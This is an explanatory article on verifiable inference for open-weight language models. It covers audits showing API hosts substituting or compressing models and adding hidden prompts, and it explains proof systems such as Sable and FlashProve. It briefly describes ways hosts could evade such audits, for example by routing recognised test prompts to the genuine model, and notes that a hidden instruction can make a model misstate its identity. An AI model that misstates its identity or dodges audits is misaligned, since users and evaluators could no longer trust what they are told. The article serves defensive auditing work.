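# Verifiable Inference of Open-Weight Language Models as a Tool for Auditing Deployed Behaviour

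## Why users cannot tell which model answered, and the concepts needed

Verifiable inference is a family of methods that attach evidence to a language model's reply so that a reader can check which model produced it. Inference means running a trained model on an input. The check is easiest to define for an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, because everyone can then compare against the same weights. A checkpoint is one specific published file of a model's weights, in a stated number format.

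Many people who use open-weight models do not run the models themselves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) points out that Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights, is so large that most users have to rent access to it. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) adds that self-hosting open models in general is not cheap, even though the weights are free. So the user sends a prompt to a hosting company through an API, the interface programs use to reach the company's servers, and gets back text.

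Users cannot tell much about how a reply was produced from its text alone. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which presents one of the newest proof systems, lists what the client cannot see: which model wrote the reply, whether the host compressed the weights more than advertised, whether it cut the answer short, and whether it made the random choices as promised. Serving a different model, or a more compressed copy, than the one advertised is called substitution. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds that hosts may delete some of the weights or rewrite the user's prompt for commercial ends. A host may also fine-tune the model (train it a little further), add a safety filter or change the default settings, and *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) concludes that the model name a provider displays does not prove that it serves the same checkpoint. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and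 colleagues, 2026) also raises concerns about billing. If a host charges for reasoning text that it keeps hidden, users cannot detect an inflated count from the reply.

Hosts that swap models usually do so for money. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes each request to one of several competing hosts. *Forty Questions* (2026) found that prices there for the same model differ by up to thirtyfold. It also found that hosts declare number formats from 16 bits per weight down to 4, and that some declare none. But a host can also swap models without intending to cheat. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a busy service that reroutes requests to a less loaded variant.

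This matters to anyone who studies how a model behaves. A safety evaluator who finds that a hosted model refuses dangerous requests has learned something about whatever the host was running that day. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports that proving which version of a model is running drew considerable attention at the meeting, partly because such proof could let an auditor check whether the deployed model is the one outside evaluators tested.

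### What measurements of hosted models have found

Gao and colleagues carried out the audit that later work builds on. In the summer of 2024 they bought replies from 31 endpoints (one endpoint is one model at one host) of nine companies, all selling access to four Llama models, and compared them with replies that they generated from the weights Meta had published. Their measure of similarity, k, counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same character. If y₁ and y₂ are reference replies and z₁ and z₂ are replies from the host, the test computes

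E[k(y₁, y₂)] + E[k(z₁, z₂)] − 2·E[k(y₁, z₁)],

where E stands for an average over many pairs. When the host serves the reference model, replies agree as often across the two groups as within them and the sum comes out near zero. A large value means that the two sources write differently.

The main task was to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text, with ten samples per prompt on average. For the two smaller models the researchers added programming tasks and general instructions. They set the bar for an accusation fairly high: an endpoint failed only if its replies differed both from the full-precision weights and from the 16-bit version that hosts commonly use, and only if this happened in at least half of ten repetitions. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, among them all four of Perplexity's and three of Amazon Bedrock's. No audit cost more than a dollar. Only two companies had disclosed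 any change that would alter the replies, and one of them, Together.ai, passed every test although it said that it compressed its models. (Liang is a co-founder of Together.ai, as the paper declares.)

Some of the differences were large. Perplexity's Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Perplexity could still have been running the right weights with a changed sampling setting, which could explain why its sample replies resembled one another more than the reference replies did. The figures are two years old and do not show what these companies serve today.

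More recently, *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested the same open-weight model on different OpenRouter hosts and could tell the hosts apart in 14 of 15 pairs. The paper attributes the differences to compression and to differing kernels, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics processor (GPU). If almost any two hosts differ detectably, a detected difference is weak evidence of cheating.

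Outright model swaps show up mostly among shadow APIs, which are unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a reseller that charged the official price for GPT-5 but returned replies matching the profile of GLM-4-9B, a small, cheap open model. *KBF* (2026) audited eleven such platforms and flagged 12 of 42 endpoints. Ten of those were advertised as Claude models, whose weights are closed. Among open-weight models, GLM-4.7 failed on two of the five platforms that offered it, based on a single round of measurement, and DeepSeek-V3.2 passed on all of them.

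A hidden prompt adds tokens (word pieces, the unit of billing) to a request. Hosts report how many tokens a prompt contained, and anyone with the model's published template can work out how many it should have contained. *AgentProv* (2026) made this comparison for 75 open-weight chat endpoints and found nine with a constant surplus, the largest being 25 tokens on a small Llama model. Five of the nine had a surplus of exactly one token, which is hardly enough for an instruction and seems more likely to come from a small difference in formatting. The method also relies on hosts to report their counts truthfully.

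Cai and colleagues used their own machines to simulate a host that tries to pass such tests. They trained classifiers to tell four open models from their 8-bit copies, using 10,000 replies from each version. Accuracy stayed between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing, whereas similar classifiers reach about 98% when separating different models. Asking a model what it is did not help either. Replies gave a family name at best, questions about size or compression got a reliable answer less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction to claim another identity usually worked. The statistical test of Gao and colleagues detected an 8-bit copy in fewer than one run in five when applied to smaller models. Gao and colleagues had reported a median detection rate of 77.4% against a mix of changes that included 8-bit copies, so the sensitivity of text-only tests is still in dispute.

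Users can test an endpoint cheaply, but the result does not prove which model answered. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, repeatedly ask an endpoint to pick from a short list, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in which answers they pick most often. With 250 requests, costing between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents, they report high detection rates across 240 combinations of advertised and substituted model. However, an endpoint that serves the right model can fail the test if its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's message) has changed. Miao and colleagues say that such a test cannot determine whether a mismatch comes from another model, an added tool or some other change in the service. A host that recognises the test questions can also send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one.

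These audits compare an endpoint's typical behaviour with a reference, but they cannot show where a particular reply came from. That requires evidence about the computation that produced the reply, so it helps to know what that computation is.

### How a model turns a prompt into a reply

A language model works on tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of layers. The program first looks up a list of numbers for each token. Each layer then transforms these lists, mostly by matrix multiplication, and uses a step called attention to mix in information from earlier tokens.

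A matrix product is a set of weighted sums. For example, multiplying a matrix with rows (3, −1) and (0, 4) by the list (2, 1) gives 2·3 + 1·(−1) = 5 and 2·0 + 1·4 = 4. The matrix entries are the weights, and training sets their values. A large model multiplies lists of thousands of numbers by matrices that hold billions of weights in total, and applies simple non-linear functions between the products.

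The last layer yields one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens could follow "The capital of France is", with logits 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "Rome". The greedy token is the one with the highest logit, here "Paris". A host that always takes the greedy token is decoding deterministically, so the same logits always lead to the same text.

Most services sample instead. They convert the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities by the softmax formula,

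pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

in which the temperature T controls how strongly high scores dominate. At T = 1 the three tokens get about 66.5%, 24.5% and 9%. The program then draws a number between 0 and 1 and reads off the token whose stretch of the line it falls in: 0.30 gives "Paris" and 0.70 gives "Lyon". The draws come from a pseudo-random generator, and a starting number, the seed, determines all of them. Two runs with the same logits and the same seed agree in every token. A host that can choose the seed could try many of them and keep the reply it likes best, which is why Solberg requires a seed that the server did not choose.

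The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the model again for the next one, until it produces a special end token or reaches a length limit. Wang and colleagues distinguish the prefill phase, in which the program processes all tokens of the prompt in parallel, from the slower decoding phase, in which it generates tokens one at a time because each choice depends on the ones before it. Changing a single token can therefore change the rest of the reply.

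Quantization, the compression mentioned earlier, stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit format has sixteen possible values. If they are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.437 becomes the integer 4, which stands for 0.4. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a model of 405 billion weights from about 810 gigabytes to about 203, so the host needs fewer GPUs. The rounding errors shift the logits slightly, which usually leaves the greedy token the same but sometimes changes it.

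Logits can shift slightly even without quantization. Hosts normally use floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the rounding depends on the order of operations. Guo and colleagues and Solberg both stress that the same weights and prompt can therefore give slightly different logits on different hardware, or on the same hardware when the server processes the prompt together with different requests from other users. If two tokens are nearly tied, these differences can determine which one the model outputs. An honest host may therefore be unable to reproduce its own reply.

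### Hashes, commitments and proofs

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the digest. Changing one digit of one weight in an 810-gigabyte checkpoint produces an entirely different digest. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same digest, so a person who has only the digest can check whether a file is the right one.

A commitment uses a hash to fix a choice before revealing it. Suppose Ana is guessing the result of a coin that Ben will toss at the other end of a telephone call. She writes down her guess m and a random string r, and sends Ben the hash of the two together, Hash(m‖r). Ben tosses the coin and announces the result. Ana then reveals m and r, and Ben checks them against the hash. The commitment is binding because Ana cannot change her guess after the toss, and hiding because Ben cannot read the guess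 beforehand. Without the random string, Ben could hash "heads" and "tails" himself and compare the results with Ana's hash. A weight commitment is a short published value that fixes a model's weights, so that a host cannot change them later without detection. Only the binding property is essential for an open-weight model, because its weights are already public.

With a single hash, checking one part of a large file requires reading the whole file. A Merkle tree allows each part to be checked separately. For a file split into eight pieces, the sender hashes each piece, hashes the digests in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one digest, the root, remains. The sender can then prove to someone who holds only the root that piece 3 belongs to the file by sending that piece and three digests: that of piece 4, the joint digest of pieces 1 and 2, and the joint digest of pieces 5 to 8. The recipient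 recomputes the root from these and checks that it matches. For a file of about a million pieces, the proof needs twenty digests.

The remaining terms describe a conversation in which a prover tries to convince a verifier that a claim is true. In an old classroom example, the verifier is colour-blind and holds two balls that look identical to him, while the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. A prover who sees two colours answers correctly every time. This property, that an honest prover with a true claim always passes, is called completeness. If the balls were the same colour, the prover could only guess, and would have about a one in a million chance of answering correctly in all twenty rounds of a twenty-round test. Soundness means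 that a false claim passes only with negligible probability, as it does here. The verifier ends up convinced that the colours differ but still does not know which ball is red. The proof is therefore zero-knowledge, meaning that it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the claim.

A proof of inference is a cryptographic proof that a stated output follows from a stated input and committed weights. The prover is usually the host, and the verifier can be the client, an auditor or anyone else. The proof arrives as a file, so the verifier is not there to make unpredictable choices, and a hash of the prover's own messages supplies them instead. To be useful, the proof must also take far less work to check than running the model would, a requirement that Infobae's *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026) lists alongside the three properties above. The same article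 compares the idea to a digital signature, which anyone can also check without holding the secret. But unlike a proof of inference, a signature only ties a message to whoever holds a key and does not show how the message was computed, so a dishonest host can sign the output of any model.

### The evidence a host can offer, and two recent systems

Solberg distinguishes four kinds of evidence. With a cryptographic proof, the host shows that the reply follows from the committed weights, and the verifier does not need to have the weights or trust the host's machines. In a re-execution check, someone who holds the weights runs the computation again and compares the results. With a statistical fingerprint, the checker takes measurements from the replies, or from numbers inside the computation, and compares them with those typical of the advertised model. Trusted hardware is a processor that signs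 a report on the program it ran, so the client relies on the chip's manufacturer instead of the host.

FlashProve is one of two cryptographic proof systems that appeared in November 2026. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team built it with collaborators at EPFL (the technical university in Lausanne), MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes it as a prototype that proves that a specific model generated a specific reply. Anthropic released it on 2 November, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Its proofs keep the weights secret but cover a whole-number version of the model with deterministic decoding.

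Sable, by Tomer Solberg of MoonMath, also replaces the model with a version that uses whole-number arithmetic. Its proof covers every token of a reply, the random draws and where the reply stops. Sable does not keep the weights secret, so Solberg intends it for open-weight models and for auditors who can handle large proofs.

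## What exactly a proof of inference states

Each Sable proof certifies one precisely worded claim, which Solberg calls a statement and writes as a list of five items:

st = (C_W, policy, x, y, n_c).

- C_W is the commitment to a set of weights W.
- The policy contains the decoding settings: the temperature, the maximum length of a reply (G_max) and the stop tokens, which end a reply.
- x is the prompt, a sequence of P tokens.
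- y is the reply, a sequence of G tokens.
- n_c is the client's nonce, a string of 256 bits that the client makes up for this request.

The statement is true if C_W is a commitment to the weights W, the integer version of the model produces the reply y token by token from x using W and a seed r, and y satisfies the stopping rule. The stopping rule requires that y ends at the first stop token or at the maximum length, whichever comes first. The integer version is deterministic once the seed is fixed, so each combination of commitment, policy, prompt and nonce has at most one correct reply.

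The verifier must get C_W from somewhere other than the host. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* makes the same point about FlashProve, noting that a customer who accepts the model's identifier from the service under test can't independently establish which model it identifies. Sable's verifier needs a second published value, a digest of the integer version's constants. A host that supplied this digest could choose the tables the model uses for functions such as the exponential.

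### The seed and the client's nonce

Solberg's formula for the seed is

r = SHA256("seed" ‖ n_c ‖ C_W ‖ SHA256(x) ‖ policy),

where SHA256 is a standard hash function, ‖ joins strings end to end and "seed" is a fixed label. For the t-th token of the reply, the program hashes r together with t and keeps 30 bits of the result as a whole number u_t. Dividing u_t by 2³⁰ gives the number between 0 and 1 that decides the draw.

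In the earlier example, the candidates "Paris", "Lyon" and "Rome" have logits 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1. Sable gives the top token, "Paris", a weight of 4,096. It divides 4,096 by the exponential of each other token's logit distance from the top and rounds the result, which gives "Lyon" 1,507 and "Rome" 554, for a total of 6,157. If u_t/2³⁰ is 0.70, the program computes 0.70 · 6,157, rounds down to 4,309, and finds the token whose range contains that number. "Paris" covers 0 to 4,095 and "Lyon" covers 4,096 to 5,602, so "Lyon" is the only token that verifies. At temperature zero the program ignores the seed and picks the token with the highest logit, or the one with the lowest vocabulary number if several tie.

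The client has to supply the nonce so that the host cannot try many seeds and keep the reply it prefers. If one reply in twenty recommends a sponsor's product, a host that tries 60 seeds has about a 95% chance of finding such a reply, and its proof would verify. The host could also change the seed if it controlled another input to the hash, such as the policy. Raising the maximum length from 1,000 tokens to 1,001 would give it an entirely new seed. Sable's verifier therefore checks the policy and recomputes the seed and every u_t itself. In Solberg's tests on a small two-layer model, the verifier rejected a proof whose sampled tokens did not follow from the seed.

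The formula does not restrain the client, who can send many nonces with the same prompt and publish only the worst reply.

### Why one pass checks every token

Checking a reply is easier than writing one, since all of its tokens already exist. Sable's prover runs the integer version once over the prompt followed by every reply token except the last. This is called teacher forcing, because the program reads the given tokens instead of its own choices. The pass covers

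S = P + G − 1

positions, or 499 for a prompt of 300 tokens and a reply of 200. The scores after the last prompt token determine the first reply token, the scores after the first reply token determine the second, and so on. The 200th token is never an input, because nothing comes after it.

A reply can be checked without circularity by feeding it to the model, because the model is causal, meaning that its scores at any position depend only on the tokens up to that position. The scores used to check the first token therefore depend only on the prompt. If that token passes, the scores used to check the second depend only on the prompt and a token already checked, and so on to the end of the reply. If a host changes token 37, the check of token 37 fails, even if every later token follows correctly from the altered text.

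Proving each step as a fresh run of the model would mean covering 300 + 301 + … + 499 = 79,900 positions instead of 499. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) also certifies the finished sequence, for the smaller models GPT-2 and Gemma 3. According to the paper, encoding the generation process itself would require either a system of equations that grows with the square of the sequence length or a computationally heavy simulation of computer memory.

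### Truncated replies and hidden prompts

Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together. The model's full reply has 200 tokens. The first 120 say yes, and the remaining 80 describe an important exception. A host that sends only the first 120 saves some computation and changes the advice. All 120 tokens match the model's output, so a proof about the tokens alone would verify. Solberg adds the stopping rule because, without it, any opening portion of a valid reply would also be valid. With the rule, verification fails because the 120th token is not a stop token and the reply has not reached its maximum length.

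The host cannot get around this by putting a stop token at position 121, because the model would have chosen a different token there. The rule also prevents a host that bills by the token from continuing past the point where the model stopped. But the client has to know which maximum applies; otherwise a host could quietly set G_max to 120 and pass.

Whether a proof exposes a hidden prompt depends on what counts as x. The statement concerns token numbers, so Solberg requires clients to convert their own prompts into tokens and check the proof against that sequence. If the host puts a secret instruction before the prompt, the model reads a longer sequence, and the client's verifier rejects the proof because it proves a different statement. A client who accepted the host's list of tokens would instead verify a reply that the secret instruction had shaped. All nine endpoints where *AgentProv*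 found surplus tokens would fail Solberg's check, including the five with only one surplus token.

Under Sable, a host can use a system prompt only if it shows the prompt to the client, which many companies would rather not do. For closed models, Song (2026) proposes a way around this in *FlashProve-Next* (a project independent of Anthropic, despite its name). The provider publishes a commitment that covers the hidden prompts, the sampling rule and the stop conditions as well as the weights. A client can then verify that the provider used the instructions it committed to, without being able to read them. This would expose a provider that swapped in a cheaper prompt for some users, but it would not show whether the committed prompt was reasonable.

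When a model searches the web, the host inserts the results into the model's input. A proof can show how the model responded to a web page, but it can't show that the page exists. Solberg counts text inserted partway through a conversation as part of the prompt only if the client can check where it came from. Song also excludes the truth of tool results from what the proof guarantees.

### How much of a reply a proof covers

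Sable's statement covers every token of a reply, while FlashProve's default policy covers only one. According to Infobae, FlashProve can handle a context of at most 1,024 tokens. According to Solberg, a proof under the default policy takes a text window of that length and certifies the greedy token that comes next. An optional policy checks every token of a stored reply, but uses a looser criterion than whether each is the greedy token. FlashProve does not check sampling, and if the host cuts a reply short, it still verifies as a shorter reply.

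Ticong reports that Anthropic's main benchmark used the one-token check. Researchers who also tested checking every reply token found no measurable difference in speed, which is plausible because a single pass already processes every position in the window.

The table compares the rules on the same example as before, a 300-token prompt and a 200-token reply that ends with a stop token. It adds Song's design, which tests a random sample of the reply and tolerates violations below a public threshold, one half by default.

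| Coverage rule | What the proof certifies | What can still pass |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sable | All 200 tokens, and that the reply ends there | No other reply to the same statement |
| FlashProve, default | One greedy token, for example the 200th, given the 499 before it | Any text in the other 199 positions |
| FlashProve, every-token option | All 200 tokens, against the looser criterion | Other tokens within the configured limits, or a shortened reply |
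| FlashProve-Next, default threshold | That fewer than half of the tokens break the sampling rule | Up to 99 wrong tokens |

The default FlashProve policy is the easiest of these to misread. In the example, the proof shows that the model would write a stop token after the 499 tokens before it. Those 499 include the first 199 tokens of the reply, which the proof takes as input, like the prompt. A host could have had a cheaper model write those 199 tokens and then run the advertised model for only the last one. The certified token would also be a weak test, since many models would stop at the end of a finished answer. Ticong notes that verifying part of a reply does not authenticate the rest.

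The one-token check is more useful if the verifier picks the position at random after receiving the reply. In a 200-token reply, one check still misses a single altered token 199 times out of 200. But if a cheaper model wrote the whole reply, and its tokens differ from the genuine model's at a fifth of the positions, one check has a 20% chance of detecting the substitution and twenty independent checks have an almost 99% chance. Certifying every token as the greedy choice in this way would take 200 proofs.

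Lowering Song's threshold from one half to one tenth makes the check stricter, but it raises the total number of computation and token samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof take about 6.6 times as much work. Song chose the default of one half to catch wholesale cheating, such as sending a request to a smaller model, and accepts that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply.

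What a proof certifies also depends on the program that checks it. FlashProve exists as a paper, as a protocol written in Lean (a language for machine-checked mathematics) and as working code, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the three match. The release includes a slow verifier written in Lean, which provably accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and a fast one written in C++. The two gave the same result on every test proof. A person still has to read the Lean statements to confirm that they mean what the paper claims.

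### What the statement leaves out about time and place

A proof of inference certifies that a reply follows from certain weights, but not which machine ran the model or when. Similarly, 391 equals 17 times 23 whether or not anyone has done the multiplication today. Song writes that FlashProve-Next's proofs are about the provider holding a valid record of the computation, "not about which GPU executed what".

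A host can produce a valid proof on GPUs rented from another company, so the proof is not evidence that the user's prompt stayed on the host's own machines. The host can also let a small model draft the reply and use the advertised model only to check the draft. Song considers this legitimate as long as every token in the final reply passes the check, because it is a common way to speed up inference. Song also sees no loophole in making the record afterwards, because that takes at least as much computation as running the model honestly.

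When the temperature is above zero, the host cannot have settled on the sampled reply in advance, because it cannot know the seed before the client sends the nonce. With greedy decoding, the nonce has no effect, so the host can store a proof and send it again whenever the same prompt comes in. Solberg regards this as harmless because the stored reply is still correct.

### When the host refuses

No proof system can force a host to answer. This matters most for sampled replies, because a host that has received the nonce can compute the reply and report an error if it dislikes the result. When the client retries with a fresh nonce, the host gets a new draw, so it regains some of the choice that the seed formula was meant to remove.

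Solberg suggests two defences. Clients can count the refusals for each prompt, or they can send nonces only under a commitment that obliges the host to answer.

Counting refusals works well against a host that wants a rare reply, because if only one reply in twenty suits it, the host has to refuse 19 times on average before it gets one. Counting is much less effective against a host that wants to suppress a rare reply. If one reply in twenty is embarrassing, the host can hide all of them by refusing 5% of requests, which looks like a slightly unreliable service. A prior commitment to answer deals with both cases if someone can enforce it. Clients can also repeat a failed request with the old nonce. The formula then returns the same seed, so the host gets no new draw and can only keep refusing.

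An honest prover has to refuse when an input pushes certain of the integer version's intermediate numbers outside their fixed ranges, because the integer version then has no defined output. Solberg looked for such inputs in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text and in 160 sequences designed to cause failures, including random bytes and a single token repeated 4,096 times. None caused a failure in any of the three models tested. An earlier version of the Qwen3-32B model had failed on prompts beginning with any of seven rare tokens, so Solberg changed the definition. The scan covered prompts but not generated text, and someone who knows the weights could deliberately search for an input that fails.

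With an open-weight model, anyone with the hardware can run the integer version and check whether a refusal was justified. Most clients lack that hardware, so an auditor would probably have to do it. With a closed model, outsiders cannot run the check, and Song points out that failures can leak information, since whether a proof succeeds may depend on numbers inside the model that the provider wants to keep secret. FlashProve-Next therefore aims for an honest failure rate of at most 2⁻²⁰ per reply, about one in a million, and calls for public refusal rules and a public log of outages. Such a log would also help clients of open-weight models, who need to know how often a service normally fails to interpret a count of refusals.

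A host can also send the reply and withhold the proof. The client then knows no more than any other API user. If a host proves only the replies that it computed honestly, every proof it issues will verify, so an auditor also needs to know how many replies came without a proof.

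## Tying the output to published weights

A Sable proof identifies its model only by the 256-bit commitment C_W, without naming the model or referring to the file that the developer released. If C_W commits to the wrong weights, the proof still verifies, but for a different model from the one the client has in mind. To connect a reply to Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the open model that Solberg uses as the main example, someone has to derive C_W from the developer's file.

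### From the downloaded file to the registry

Anyone can download the checkpoint, hash it and compare the digest with the one on the developer's download page. If the person who computes the commitment C_W starts from a doctored copy on a mirror site, every later cryptographic step will still work, but for the doctored copy. The mistake will be discovered only when someone else computes C_W from the genuine file and gets a different value.

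The next step converts the checkpoint's 16-bit weights into whole numbers from −127 to 127, because the proof covers only integer arithmetic. Solberg's conversion program first rotates the model's internal coordinates by a fixed random matrix, which spreads out extreme values so that rounding introduces less error. It then rounds the weights and runs the model on 1,024 tokens of English technical text to choose the remaining scales. Solberg publishes the program, the seed of the random matrix and the text along with the commitment, so anyone with a suitable GPU can repeat the conversion. Converting Qwen2.5-32B takes under four minutes, and two runs gave bit-identical results.

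Repeating the conversion shows that the program turns this checkpoint into these integers, but not that the program is harmless. If the program made a small edit to one layer, everyone who ran it would still get the same C_W, so somebody also has to read the code or test the integer version against the original model.

A recomputed digest can also differ from the published C_W even when the model is the same. The program uses floating-point arithmetic for the rotation and the weight scales, and Solberg warns that other hardware can give a different result in rare ties, where a value lies halfway between two integers. Every step from the integer weights onward is exact and gives the same result on any computer. An auditor who gets a mismatch can't tell from the two digests whether a single weight is off by one or the whole model is different. To find out, they would need the integer weights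 behind the published C_W. They could hash those weights to confirm that they produce C_W, then compare them entry by entry with their own.

Before hashing the integer weights, Sable arranges them in columns of up to 2²³ numbers (about 8.4 million) and doubles the length of each column with a Reed-Solomon code. For example, if a column holds only two weights, 3 and 2, they become the coefficients of the line f(X) = 3 + 2X, and the encoded column lists the values of f at 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 5, 7, 9 and 11. Changing the first weight to 4 gives 6, 8, 10 and 12. Two different lines share at most one point, so any change to the weights alters at least three of the four values. A full-length column gives a polynomial with 2²³ coefficients, which Sable evaluates at 2²⁴ points, keeping only remainders modulo a prime of about 2.13 billion. Any change to the column alters more than half of those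 values. Checking a few random positions in the encoded column is therefore very likely to catch a single changed weight, which a spot check of an unencoded file would almost always miss.

The encoded columns then go into Merkle trees. Each leaf holds four neighbouring positions of every column of the same length, and each tree stops at a level of 128 digests instead of continuing to a single root. C_W is the SHA-256 hash of these top digests for all the weights. Anyone with the integer weights can compute it, since the calculation uses no secrets or random numbers. If the publisher makes an error in encoding or hashing, honest proofs fail to match the published value, so the error would show up quickly.

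A registry lists C_W next to the model's name. If it lists the commitment of a cheap model under the name of an expensive one, a host can serve the cheap model with valid proofs. But anyone can redo the steps above and expose the false entry, so in Solberg's view clients need to trust only that recomputation. A client without a GPU can rely on any party that has honestly recomputed the value, not necessarily the developer, the host or the registry's operator. Clients should still compare the entries they see with others, because a dishonest registry could show one client a false value and everyone else the correct one.

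The registry also needs more than one entry per model, because Sable computes a separate commitment for each shape (the number and length of the sequences that one proof covers).

The proof includes the top digests of the weight trees. The verifier hashes them and compares the result with C_W before doing any heavy computation, so a host that commits to other weights fails immediately. A host that sends the right digests but computes with other weights fails later, when the verifier checks that random leaves of the trees, opened in the proof, fit the computation. Solberg's test suite includes a proof made with different weights, which the verifier must reject.

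### Constants outside the weights

The weight commitment, C_W, covers only the integer weights, and the value each integer represents depends on the scale of its column. The integer 87 represents about 0.34 at a scale of 1/256 and about 0.68 at 1/128, but C_W is the same in both cases. Sable's verifier therefore also needs h_circ, a digest of all the constants outside the weight commitment: the scales, the shifts applied after each matrix product, the tables for functions such as the exponential, and the model's configuration and shape.

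Some of these constants are trained parameters, so C_W alone does not fix everything the developer trained. Qwen2.5 adds learned numbers, called biases, inside every attention layer. Sable treats them as constants because including them among the committed columns would make every proof larger. The verifier calculates with the biases directly instead.

In an experiment on two Qwen3 models, Solberg changed only calibration constants, dividing the available precision differently between two quantities in the attention step. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, rose by 2.6 and 3.0 points. A host that could choose the constants could also lower the scores. It could shrink one layer's contribution to almost nothing, or replace the table that turns logits into sampling probabilities, and its proofs would still carry the right C_W.

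The client therefore can't accept h_circ or C_W from the host, and has to get both from the registry or compute them independently. In Solberg's tests, the verifier rejected a proof whose constants differed from its own.

The tables are easier to reproduce than the weights. The program calculates each entry in double precision, then recalculates it to 60 digits if it is close to a rounding boundary, so every machine produces the same table. The weight scales depend on the floating-point steps of the conversion, and rare ties can also affect them.

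### What a client has to trust when the weights are hidden

FlashProve's commitment has to conceal the weights, so it contains random values, like the string r that Ana added to her guess. An outsider can't recompute such a commitment unless the prover reveals those values, even if the model's weights are public. According to Help Net Security, the client downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment. The client has to rely on someone's assurance that this commitment belongs to the advertised model, and in Infobae's description that assurance comes from the model's provider.

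This arrangement can be reasonable if the provider and the host are different companies. A developer could publish the identifier of a closed model that several cloud companies resell. Customers could then use proofs to check the reseller and would have to trust only the developer. The developer can also use proofs to check its own servers, since it knows which weights it committed to. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions this as an incentive for AI companies, which want to protect deployed models against tampering and against their own insiders. But when the developer runs the service itself, the company being examined also vouches for the identifier. Ticong reports that Anthropic has announced no integration of FlashProve into its commercial Claude services, so the problem has not yet come up there.

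Even a self-issued identifier lets people compare replies over time. Suppose an evaluator tests a closed model in March and keeps the proofs, and a customer receives proofs under the same identifier in June. Both know their certified replies follow from the same weights, although neither knows what they are. The evaluator needs only the ordinary interface.

The identifier is much weaker evidence for claims about the weights themselves, such as how large the model is or how the developer trained it. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a commitment to hidden weights does not by itself establish that they perform the computation the declared architecture suggests. An auditor who receives the weights and the commitment's random values in confidence can recompute the commitment and inspect the weights, but clients then have to trust the auditor instead of the provider.

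Hidden weights create a technical problem for Sable as well. Its soundness theorem assumes that every committed weight lies between −127 and 127. Larger weights could push sums past the prime, where they start again from zero, and a false equation could look true. With an open model, whoever recomputes C_W also sees that the weights are in range. With a closed model, Solberg would need an extra proof of this for each release. That proof would require about 33 billion table lookups, under 5% of the number in one proof of a 16,384-token sequence, but Solberg has not built it.

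Song's design includes a proof of this kind, which the provider publishes once, along with the identifier. The proof shows that the provider formed the commitment properly, meaning that every stored weight is a legal value in the declared number format and the encoding is correct. For a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights, making the proof took about an hour on a consumer GPU, and checking it took a minute on a CPU. The proof does not establish that the weights belong to the advertised model.

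### How proofs wear out a commitment

The code that makes weights easy to check also lets a client recover them from enough encoded values. In the two-weight example, anyone who learns two of the four encoded values can draw the line through them and read off both weights. Likewise, any 2²³ of the 2²⁴ values in a full-length Sable column determine the whole column. Each proof opens 153 random leaves out of 2²², and each leaf contains four encoded values from every column. The encoded weights stay the same from one proof to the next while the opened positions change, so a client who keeps the proofs gradually collects enough values to recover the model.

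If no leaf ever came up twice, half of the leaves would take 2²¹/153, or about 13,700 proofs. Random draws do repeat, so after T proofs the client expects to hold a fraction

1 − e^(−153·T/2²²)

of the leaves. That is 3.6% after 1,000 proofs and 31% after 10,000. It reaches one half at T = 2²² · ln 2 / 153, which is about 19,000. The client can then recover every weight by solving linear equations. A larger model does not take more proofs, because it has more columns and each leaf reveals values from all of them. Clients can also pool their proofs, so a hundred clients need only 190 each. A single GPU running Sable's prover on Qwen2.5-32B takes 92.5 seconds for a sequence of 4,096 tokens, and would issue 19,000 such proofs in about three weeks.

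This is harmless for an open-weight model, since the client could already download the weights. Solberg acknowledges that a provider that used Sable for a closed model would end up publishing that model. The same applies to a company that wants to keep its fine-tuned version of an open model private.

A leak can still be harmful even when the weights are public. The proof also reveals intermediate values of the computation, and when one proof covers several sequences, its verifier sees values from all of them. Solberg therefore restricts a batch to sequences from one client, unless the verifier is an auditor entitled to see everyone's prompts.

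Mixing random numbers into each column delays its recovery but does not prevent it. Song proves this for any hash-based commitment of the kind used here, as long as proofs keep opening the same encoded weights in public. Ordinary decoding recovers a column once the number of revealed positions reaches the column's length plus the number of random values added to it. Adding fresh random masks to each proof does not prevent recovery either, because the verifier still has to read the unchanged encoded values.

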